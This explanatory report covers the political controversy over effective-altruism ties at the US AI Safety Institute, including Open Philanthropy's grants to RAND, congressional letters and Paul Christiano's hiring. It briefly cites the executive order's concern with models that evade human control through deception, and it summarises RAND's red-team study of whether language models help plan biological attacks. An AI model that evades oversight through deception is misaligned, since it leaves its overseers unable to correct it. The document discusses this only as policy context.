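# Effective-altruism ties as a political liability for the US AI Safety Institute

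## The institute, effective altruism and the funders involved

The US AI Safety Institute is a small office in the US Department of Commerce that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and helps write guidance on AI safety. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Within weeks of the 2023 announcement, members of the House Science Committee sent a letter questioning a research award that the institute planned to make to the think tank RAND. The letter did not mention effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, but press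 coverage linked the award to it. Part of the EA movement prioritizes preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, and opponents have raised the institute's links to the movement several times since.

### NIST and its reputation for neutrality

NIST opened in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988, according to *NIST*, a profile by the engineering association IEEE. NIST describes itself in an archived mission statement as a non-regulatory agency that promotes innovation and industrial competitiveness by advancing measurement science, standards and technology. Much of that work rests on traceability, an unbroken chain of comparisons between a working instrument and a national reference. This allows a buyer and a seller who distrust each other to accept the same scales. NIST's stated values commit its staff to being honest and independent and to providing "an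 objective perspective".

NIST cannot require anyone to use its work, but it has considerable influence. Gross (2025) recounts in *NIST’s AI standards eyed as inspiration for federal regulation* that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, NIST helped investigate why the buildings fell, and its findings changed building codes. Private companies widely adopted its 2014 cybersecurity framework. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system, won praise from both parties at congressional hearings in 2025. A legal analyst told Gross that "Congress likes NIST because NIST doesn't issue regulations". But a management consultant in the same article called the agency's work "the soft law before the hard law hits", meaning that a voluntary NIST document may later become the basis for a binding rule.

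Suspicion of bias does more damage to NIST than to a regulator, because a regulator keeps its legal powers while NIST relies entirely on companies and legislators being willing to believe its results. Avoiding that suspicion is harder in AI testing, where there is no agreed reference for "dangerous" as there is for the kilogram. Somebody must first decide which dangers to look for, and a tester's beliefs can affect that choice even if the test itself is sound.

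### How the institute came about

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, 270 days to write guidelines for developing and testing AI, including procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. A separate section told the Commerce Secretary to make companies report the training plans, security measures and red-team results for their most powerful models. Until the department set its own threshold, this requirement covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The reports went to the federal government under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial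 supplies for national defence, and NIST itself received no power to demand anything.

Neither section names an institute. Two days after the order was signed, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced one in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The institute was to support the tasks in the order and, above all, evaluate the most advanced models. The announcement coincided with the AI Safety Summit in Britain, and the department promised to work with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

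From the start, the institute's remit covered both extreme risks from AI and discrimination. The order's definition of a model that needs special scrutiny includes models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. That last risk is close to what effective altruists fear most. But the order also devotes a principle to discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, and *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, lists mitigating algorithmic discrimination among the new institute's jobs.

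The institute's funding came later, in March 2024, when Congress's spending bill for that fiscal year allowed NIST up to $10 million to establish it, as Senate Democrats announced in *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First of Its Kind Funding*. Two Republicans and two Democrats who had lobbied for the money together welcomed it, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young in *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). By then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had chosen Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its first chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

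The institute's budget has hardly grown. In November 2026, the Associated Press put it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, in a report that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years.

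The institute has never had power to regulate. Car makers must meet federal safety standards informed by government crash tests, but AI developers share their models with the institute voluntarily. Under its first testing agreements, made with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, and NIST presented the work as a continuation of its 120 years of measurement. Testing before a model's release, known as pre-deployment evaluation, therefore depends on whether companies are willing to take part. As Transformer pointed out, nobody at those companies or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to act on the findings. The Congressional Research Service, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also found that Congress had passed no act giving broad authority to regulate AI.

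Congress has not written the institute's duties into statute. An administration created it, so a later one can reshape it, as happened after President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Brookings, in *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, argued for permanent authorisation and a staff of "nonpartisan technical experts". The mandate that NIST now publishes under *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still provides for voluntary agreements and standards. It directs the office to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The examples do not include loss of human control, and bias does not appear anywhere in the mandate.

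### Effective altruism and its turn towards AI

Effective altruism grew out of an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Most people agree that they should save a drowning child even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that if distance makes no moral difference, they should also give up comforts to save lives abroad. According to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do with their money, whereas older evaluators looked at overheads and executive pay. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities.

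Global poverty remains one of the movement's three main causes, along with the suffering of farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which Richard Chappell, a philosopher and EA proponent, called "the most controversial one". Longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future of humanity is a leading moral priority, led the movement from malaria nets to AI. As an invented example, suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. An action that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million then saves a million lives on average (10<sup>12</sup> × 10<sup>-6</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup>), more than almost any charity could. Although the movement was built on evaluating charities, this result depends wholly on two numbers that nobody can measure, and critics of the movement's science often begin there.

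Much of effective altruism's concern with AI came from the rationalists, an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity. The two movements share many members. Many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed that AI could bring both great benefit and great harm, as Forlini (2026) describes in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. A government office looking for people able to test AI models would therefore find a good number of effective altruists among the applicants.

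Effective altruism's reputation was already poor when the institute opened. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been its most visible champion and said he went into finance to make a fortune he could give away. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, the day after the Commerce Department announced the institute, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. Nonprofits that had counted on FTX's charitable fund lost promised grants, and some had to return money they had received. None of this involved the institute's work, but many people in Washington first heard of effective altruism through coverage of a fraud trial.

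### Open Philanthropy

The fraud left the movement more dependent on its largest funder. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna launched a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011 to give away his fortune. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, came to direct that giving, and it was funding AI safety research before OpenAI existed, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly to attract other donors. Transformer's comparisons imply that it has given away roughly $4 billion. Anyone who has done AI safety research outside a company or a university department has a fair chance of having received some of that money, directly or through an employer. RAND, the think tank that the institute planned to fund in 2023, was one recipient.

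Transformer is another. Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and it says so in its articles.

### Four kinds of tie

That disclosure concerns money, the easiest tie to document. A tie to the institute is a documented link of one of four kinds: money received, past or present employment, membership of a movement, or shared belief. These often occur together, and people conflate them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says he is not part of effective altruism, but he has publicly signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Whether that makes him a member depends on how membership is defined. The pledge is not evidence of a financial tie, and it is only weak evidence of what he believes.

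The remedy depends on the kind of tie. For example, an official might have to grade how much a company's new model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

- **Money.** If a funder with an interest in the result pays part of the official's salary, the agency can disclose the payment, end it, or give the job to someone else.
- **Employment.** If the official worked for the company last year, the agency can keep her off that company's models and let her grade the others.
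- **Membership.** If she belongs to a movement and attends its conferences, there is no payment to return. The sensible check is whether fellow members stand to gain from the grade.
- **Belief.** If she thinks that AI may end humanity, no rule can recuse her from the thought, and a rule that barred her for it would be a test of opinion. What protects the result is a method that a colleague of the opposite opinion can repeat and get the same grade.

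Commentators often confuse these ties with four separate complaints about the institute: uncompetitive awards, weak research, ideological bias and partisan loyalty. Each complaint needs its own evidence. An award can lack competition even if the winner has no ties to anyone, and research can be weak whoever funds it. A charge of ideological bias needs some sign that a belief changed a decision or a finding. Effective altruism is not a political party, but its politics can suggest partisan loyalty. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left.

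### Two older lines of criticism

Researchers on the social effects of AI criticized effective altruism's influence before the institute existed. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, known for an earlier paper on the dangers of large language models, responded to an open letter that called for a pause in AI training. They described longtermism as a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI systems already do, and pointed to exploited workers, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. On this view, focusing on existential risk (the risk that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses control of its future) takes money and political attention away from people already harmed by biased systems, and flatters the companies by making their products sound all-powerful.

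Effective altruists usually reply that the two concerns do not compete, since both call for independent testing and for companies that answer for their products. They add that a disaster within a few decades would kill people now alive, so people need not be longtermists to fear it. Some evidence supports them. In survey experiments with about 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about AI catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about bias or misinformation. But that result is about public attention, and inside an office with $10 million a year the two do compete, because staff who spend a month on biological weapons do not spend it on hiring software. Even so, it would be hard to blame effective altruists for the removal of bias from the institute's mandate, which happened under an administration hostile to them.

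Opponents of regulation, by contrast, think the danger is exaggerated and fear that the exaggeration will produce rules that slow American companies in a race with China. Some add that such rules benefit incumbents. Bloomberg Government, in *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, reported that groups representing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft were lobbying to make the institute permanent, while JD Vance, then vice president-elect, had told a Senate hearing that over-regulation would help only established firms. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in 2025, it complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The institute has no regulatory power, so this objection makes more sense if NIST's guidance tends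 to become law.

Effective altruists answer that a small chance of an enormous loss justifies precaution, and that testing is the way to learn whether the fear is exaggerated. They can also point out that the worry has spread well beyond them. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and she reads the attacks on the movement as an attempt to discredit that wider anxiety before it leads to legislation. A poll cannot show that the danger is real. The dispute is about how likely the worst outcomes are and whether anyone can estimate that well enough to base policy on it. An official's past employer or source of pay doesn't settle either question.

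### The episodes in date order

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | House Science Committee members | Question the institute's planned research award to RAND |
| March 2024 | Unnamed NIST staff | Threaten to resign over the expected hiring of Paul Christiano, according to a press report |
| April 2024 | Commerce Department | Names Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, the institute's head of AI safety |
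| June 2025 | Commerce Department | Renames the institute and drops "safety" from its title |
| April 2026 | White House | Removes Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into his job as director, as Transformer reported |
| September 2026 | Pentagon leaders | Attack effective altruism by name, one of them calling its ideology "dangerous", as Forlini reported |

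## The planned award to RAND and the House Science Committee's letter of December 2023

Journalists were writing about Open Philanthropy's money in Washington before the institute existed. On 13 October 2023, two and a half weeks before Biden signed the executive order, Brendan Bordelon of Politico published *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington*. According to a summary in a Fortune newsletter four days later (Lazzaro, 2023), he reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Such fellows are specialists who work in a government office for a limited time while an outside organisation pays their salaries. The arrangement gives the office expertise it could not otherwise afford and puts people the funder considers well chosen near the staff who write policy.

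The story centred on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places AI specialists in agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A week after the Politico story, Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several wealthy AI policy groups had opened in the capital within months. Most had links to effective altruism, and some wanted limits on the development of advanced models. Lazzaro had relayed Politico's findings, but Matsakis did her own reporting, so two newsrooms had described the same network before the AI Safety Institute was announced.

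Lazzaro's claim that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" is only partly right. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures list their grants online with dates and amounts. But a lobbyist or citizen who met one of these fellows in a Senate office could not easily have known who paid the fellow's salary.

Outside funding of government staff was also an old practice. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and in 2022 Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was helping to fund the placement of associates in the White House science office. Open Philanthropy stood out because it publicly held the view that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and it was paying for people in the offices that would decide what to do about that. The reporting established who paid and where the fellows worked.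 To show that the money changed policy, a critic would also need evidence such as a provision that a fellow wrote and that the office would not have adopted otherwise.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND

RAND is a nonprofit think tank that grew out of research for the US Air Force after the Second World War and still does most of its work for the federal government. Its president, Jason Matheny, had earlier run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and worked in the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy cited his record in those jobs as a reason for supporting RAND under him.

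It made two gifts in 2023, which together make up the $16 million that critics later quoted. Good Ventures lists the April gift as *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) and the October gift as *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Smaller gifts followed, listed as *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

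| Date | Amount | Use that Matheny chose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training; a research fund on emerging technology and security |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Technology policy training; the research fund; the Pardee RAND Graduate School; a new centre for China studies |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training; the research fund |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |

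Open Philanthropy also lists a $5 million gift from 2024 and a $6 million gift connected with RAND's centre for technology and security policy, which brings the publicly described gifts to $32 million. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a compilation of tax filings, puts Good Ventures' giving to RAND higher, at $39.3 million for 2023 and 2024 alone, and includes a separate $10 million gift in 2023 whose only stated purpose is general support. So the $16 million figure may well be too low even for 2023.

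Good Ventures supplied nearly four-fifths of the $50 million in grants that Grantable counts for RAND between 2020 and 2024, and the next largest giver supplied $3 million. The filings behind that count leave out government contracts, which are RAND's main income. RAND takes in more than $300 million a year, so $16 million was around 5% of a year's revenue. That money would have made little difference to work such as Air Force logistics, but it was probably a large part of the budget for RAND's new AI policy programme.

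Open Philanthropy left Matheny to decide how to spend the money, and some of his choices, such as a graduate school and a China centre, have no obvious connection with existential risk. This discretion gave the funder less control over the research than a grant for a named project would have, but it also made the gifts a sign of confidence in Matheny, whom Open Philanthropy had picked partly for his views and judgment. Open Philanthropy filed the October gift under its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", on the recommendation of Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grants on AI governance, so RAND could not plausibly have called it a general donation that happened to come from an AI funder.

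### RAND's part in the executive order

In mid-December 2023, Politico published another article on the subject by Bordelon, *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*. He reported that Matheny had acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it. RAND staff, including a senior information scientist, had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in section 4, which directs NIST to write guidelines and requires companies to report on their most powerful models.

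A RAND spokesperson replied that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the provisions. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, recounted the exchange in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz thought the spokesperson was playing down RAND's work, so his one-line summary of the reply is unlikely to favor RAND. In both accounts, RAND contributed to the text before Biden signed it, but they differ over how much.

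Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, the director of RAND's technology and security policy centre, had given to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. This overlap is weaker evidence that RAND wrote the passages than it looks, because Alstott testified in public and anyone drafting the order could have taken his ideas from the transcript. Several of the ideas in section 4, including red-teaming, were also common in AI policy that summer, so the overlap fits equally well with RAND having said what many specialists were saying.

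There is also an ordinary explanation for RAND's involvement. Federal agencies routinely ask RAND for advice, and Cruz's own letter mentions a research centre that RAND operates for the Department of Homeland Security. Open Philanthropy's money could have changed the order only by changing what RAND's staff recommended. Open Philanthropy's confidence in Matheny suggests that he already shared some of its concerns, so he might have given the same advice without the gift. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, a critical account of this network, notes that Matheny and Ben Buchanan, another Biden official, had ties to the Georgetown think tank CSET. It accepts that this does not show that CSET or its donors dictated their opinions.

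The more awkward tie was to Anthropic, which had named Matheny to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body with a say in choosing the company's directors. Cruz wrote in September 2024 that Matheny was one of its five members, but Matheny had stepped down in December 2023, according to Anthropic, to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. While the White House was drafting the order, though, he was both the head of a think tank that was contributing text and a trustee of a company that the text would cover. Tasha McCauley, whom Cruz called an advocate of effective altruism, likewise held a part-time post at RAND while she sat on OpenAI's board, which she left in November 2023. Both companies had a commercial interest in the rules, so these positions would have raised a conflict-of-interest question even without any link to effective altruism.

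It is less clear whether the order served those companies. Cruz argued that it protected "powerful and established AI companies". But the reporting threshold for most models was so high that no developer had publicly claimed to have reached it when Biden signed, so the biggest companies would have been the first that had to report. His objection is stronger over a longer period, because if the threshold had stayed the same while computing became cheaper, smaller companies with fewer lawyers to handle the paperwork would have reached it too.

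### The letter of 14 December 2023

Six members of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, on 14 December 2023, when the institute was six weeks old. They were the top Republican and the top Democrat on the full committee and on the two subcommittees closest to the matter. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office, lists Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the Republican chairman, and Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat, for the full committee; Mike Collins, a Republican from Georgia, and Haley Stevens, a Democrat from Michigan, for the subcommittee on research and technology; and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, for the subcommittee on investigations and oversight.

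The lawmakers had learned that NIST intended to fund AI safety research by outside organisations. One of their complaints was that NIST had published no notice of funding and held no competition. An agency uses such a notice to announce what research it wants, who may apply and how it will choose. Without one, other research groups do not know that they can apply, and nobody outside the agency can compare the winner with the groups that lost. Federal rules permit awards without competition in some circumstances, so the lack of a notice did not by itself show that NIST had broken them.

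A lack of competition also makes any tie look worse. If NIST had invited competing proposals and independent reviewers had ranked RAND first, it could have answered questions about Open Philanthropy by publishing the rankings. An agency that picks a recipient privately has no such record to show, and an outsider who learns that the recipient shares a funder with many people in the field will naturally suspect that the connection decided the award.

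The members also criticised the research itself, writing that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not been improved by answering criticism from subject experts. They meant that researchers in the field tended to cite one another, and that outside specialists, such as biologists in the case of biological weapons, had not tested their conclusions. They added that people in the field disagreed about its scope, categories and definitions. That disagreement was a practical problem for an institute whose remit ran from discrimination in hiring to the loss of human control. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* reported examples of what the members wanted NIST to avoid, including evaluation methods of doubtful validity and research that companies kept secret.

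The lawmakers asked NIST to hold its funding recipients to the same standards of scientific quality as other federally funded researchers, and requested a staff briefing on how the institute would make awards and use its funds. They also warned that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right", because new tests for the trustworthiness of large language models could take years to develop, even before accounting for how different industries would use the models. The White House had given NIST 270 days to produce its guidelines, and 45 had passed. NIST was therefore under pressure from the President to move quickly and from its oversight committee to slow down. The deadline may explain why an office with few staff would look for an experienced contractor and skip a competition, though nobody at NIST gave that reason publicly.

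In the letter, the signatories praised NIST's work on AI and recalled their support for it in earlier laws. They did not mention effective altruism or Open Philanthropy, and they did not complain about ideology or party. The letter's only reference to RAND is in footnote 11, which cites a RAND study as an example of research without robust review. Readers at the time who had only the letter did not see the matter as one of effective altruism. Nextgov's report and COSSA's summary for social scientists, *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, mention neither RAND nor Open Philanthropy.

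A reader can accept every sentence of the letter without holding any opinion about effective altruism, and NIST could have met every request in it without asking what anyone believed. The members may still have had the movement in mind and chosen tactful words. People who think effective altruists dominate AI safety research often call it "self-referential", and the members' concern with how industries use AI resembles the older criticism that a focus on catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms.

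### The study in footnote 11

The footnote concerned whether AI models help people carry out biological attacks, a question central to the institute's work. In October 2023 three RAND researchers, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest, published preliminary results in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They had recruited people to play attackers and plan an attack in a fictional scenario. Some teams could use a large language model as well as the internet, and others had only the internet. The comparison matters because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little to the danger.

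The preliminary report did not yet include the result of that comparison. Mouton and his colleagues wrote that the models had not produced explicit instructions for making a biological weapon, but had given guidance that could help someone plan an attack. They said it remained an open question whether this guidance went beyond what was already available online.

In January 2024, about six weeks after the letter, RAND published the full results of its study of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. The main comparison involved around a dozen teams of three, whose members had up to 80 hours each over seven weeks. Experts scored each plan for whether the biology would work and whether the attackers could carry it out. Access to a language model did not produce a statistically significant increase in the plans' viability. The researchers concluded that planning such an attack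 was beyond what the models of the time could help with, but cautioned that they had not measured how far beyond it was.

A result like this from so few teams is weak evidence of safety. When each group contains only a handful of teams, one talented team can shift the average more than a modest benefit from the AI would, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The models it tested were also from 2023. In June 2025 two other RAND authors, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that newer models could guide people without special training through difficult laboratory work, and that companies' safety tests were underestimating this. They based their case on the models' answers and on an argument about how much hands-on skill the work requires, without a controlled comparison between teams. Mouton and his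 colleagues had tested different models, so both publications can be right.

On the evidence available in December 2023, the footnote was partly fair. RAND had released early findings on an alarming subject before publishing the comparison that would show whether they mattered, and outside specialists had had little chance to examine the method. A reader who saw only a headline about chatbots and biological attacks would have been more worried than the later results justified. However, RAND had called the findings preliminary and had stated the open question itself. The study was also an odd example of the failing that the members described, because it had a control group, independent scoring and a question that could have come out either way. This is close to what the committee was asking AI safety researchers to do.

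The January result is also evidence against the suspicion that Open Philanthropy's money committed RAND to exaggerating the danger. Three months after receiving the $10.5 million gift, RAND published a finding that the models gave no measurable help, which its funder's critics could use. One such finding does not show that all of RAND's publications are unbiased.

### Politico's unnamed sources and the fate of the award

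The committee members did not name the planned recipient in their letter. Politico, citing unnamed people, reported that it was RAND. Readers already knew from Politico's earlier reporting that Open Philanthropy funded RAND and that effective altruists had shaped Open Philanthropy. Later retellings therefore presented a bipartisan letter about grant procedure as an early warning about effective altruism at the institute.

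Politico's unnamed sources may well have been right that RAND was in line for the money. RAND had experience with the kind of testing the institute needed, and the committee members chose a RAND study as their example of weak research, which would be a natural choice if they knew about the planned award. But the study was prominent enough that they could have cited it anyway, so the letter is consistent with Politico's account but does not confirm it.

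In response, a NIST spokesperson said the agency was exploring a competitive process for research partnerships connected with the institute and had made no decisions. This addressed the complaint about competition, at least as a promise, but the spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that NIST had discussed an award with RAND.

No evidence has emerged that NIST ever made the award. The institute had no appropriation of its own until March 2024, so any earlier award would have had to come from other NIST funds. In September 2024, Cruz wrote to Matheny about federal money that had gone to RAND. He cited two contracts from the Department of Homeland Security, one of which RAND had received without competition in June 2022. A noncompetitive award from the AI Safety Institute would have supported his argument better than either contract, but he did not mention one. He did demand a list of every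 federal grant and contract on AI that RAND had received since January 2021, so he may have suspected that there were others. His main interest was online speech, and he could have missed a small agreement. The plan, if it was ever firm, most likely lapsed after the committee's letter.

The institute suffered little immediate harm. Congress funded it three months after the letter, and several signatories later supported making it permanent by law. NIST had lost or given up one research partner before the work began.

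### Senator Cruz's letters of 2024

Cruz also raised these ties in a letter to Commerce Secretary Raimondo on 1 July 2024, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Unlike the House letter, it named the effective altruism movement. He sent similar letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*.

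Cruz asked about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities, nonprofits and some other organisations lend employees to federal agencies and go on paying them. Agencies do not have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office. Cruz noted that the White House claimed to have finished all the actions due within 180 days of the order but had hired only 150 people for AI work, and he wondered whether borrowed staff had done the rest of the work. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) described the inquiry as one into technology money behind Biden's AI staff.

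He gave two examples of outside funding. One was Schmidt's support for staff in the White House science office. The other was Moskovitz, whom he called "a leader of the 'Effective Altruism' movement." Citing a March 2024 New York Post article, he accused Moskovitz of paying the salaries of "his fellows" at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. He concluded that "large AI technology companies" were in effect influencing policy from the inside.

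That conclusion goes further than the examples support. Moskovitz's money came from Facebook, but a grant from Open Philanthropy is not a payment by an AI company. Cruz could support a narrower and quite reasonable complaint. Outside funders were paying people who worked on federal policy, no central record showed who they were, and Congress could not judge requests for more staff without that information. Commerce was asking for 33 more positions at NIST for AI research, standards and testing. Cruz asked for the name, office, duties and written agreement of every borrowed employee in the department by 15 July. He wrote that his staff had already approached the department and received no response.

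Cruz mentioned the institute only in a footnote. He cited Paul Christiano as an official with close ties to a leading company because Christiano had once run a research team at OpenAI. Raimondo had made Christiano the institute's head of AI safety in April, but Cruz wrongly described him as head of the whole institute. Cruz did not connect him with effective altruism, although press reports had done so since March.

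By September, less than eight weeks before the presidential election, Cruz had turned to party politics. In the letter to Matheny he wrote of NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards" and accused the Biden administration of using AI safety as a new way to censor conservatives. He listed RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Matheny's seat on the board of Horizon, and claimed that the leaders of such organisations were funding Kamala Harris's campaign. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, though it was connected to OpenAI, having given it $30 million in 2017. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) lists five requests to RAND, covering its part in the order, its staff, its federal money and its meetings.

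Cruz described the October 2023 and April 2023 gifts as $16 million to advance "work on potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", which is Open Philanthropy's label for its own programme. His wording reads as though RAND had received all the money to study AI risk, but Matheny had also put some of it towards training, a graduate school and research on China.

The House members and Cruz objected to different things. The House members wanted an open competition and better research, which NIST could provide. Cruz's July letter called for disclosure, which Commerce could also have provided. His September letter treated the effective-altruism ties as signs of party loyalty, and no grant procedure would have satisfied that objection. Late in 2024 he wrote to the Justice Department about foreign influence on American AI policy and attacked the agreement that the United States and Britain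 had signed in April to align their methods of evaluating AI models. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he complained that Congress had never directed the administration to work with Britain on this and that the administration had not given Congress a copy of the agreement.

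## The March 2024 report that NIST staff threatened to resign over Paul Christiano

In March 2024, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign because the AI Safety Institute was about to hire Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the site linked to effective altruism. Earlier objections had concerned a research award and had come from members of Congress and the press. The new objections apparently came from inside the agency, from people with no obvious political motive.

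### Christiano's work before the institute

Christiano studied mathematics at MIT and earned a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*) and came to lead its language model alignment team. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.

Christiano is best known for helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. A newly trained language model only continues text, with no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully. To change that, people compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one in each pair. Developers train a second model to predict those choices so that it can score any answer automatically, then adjust the language model over many rounds towards answers with high scores. The people giving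 feedback only need to recognise a good answer, so they don't have to write or define one.

The method made chatbots fit for public use. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI scientist, credits it with giving OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. But the method trains a model towards whatever people approve of, so it works less well once the model's output is too complicated for them to judge. Christiano told BetaKit that it "will probably break down at some point".

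Christiano wrote on LessWrong, the rationalists' discussion site, that he left OpenAI because he wanted to do more theoretical work and thought the company was not the best place for it (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*). He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for alignment methods that would still work on much more capable systems. He also started a project to test companies' models from outside, which later became part of a separate organisation, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). The project was close to what the institute had been set up to do, and few people had experience of such work in early 2024.

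### His ties to effective altruism

VentureBeat described Christiano as "known for his ties" to effective altruism and longtermism but gave no example. Several ties are on record, and they vary widely in significance.

VentureBeat did not mention any payment to Christiano or his organisations from an effective-altruism funder. One financial link is Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI in 2017, the year he joined, but the connection is distant because he was one of many employees there. After he joined the government, NIST's staff page *Paul Christiano* (2024) listed him as a federal employee, unlike the fellows whose salaries outside funders were paying.

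Filan (2021) introduced Christiano in a podcast interview as a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk and had close links to the effective altruism movement. That title can mean anything from a salaried job to an occasional visit.

Christiano's position at Anthropic mattered more. He was one of the first members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, as was Zachary Robinson, whom Anthropic identifies as the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. RAND's Jason Matheny had also been a member.

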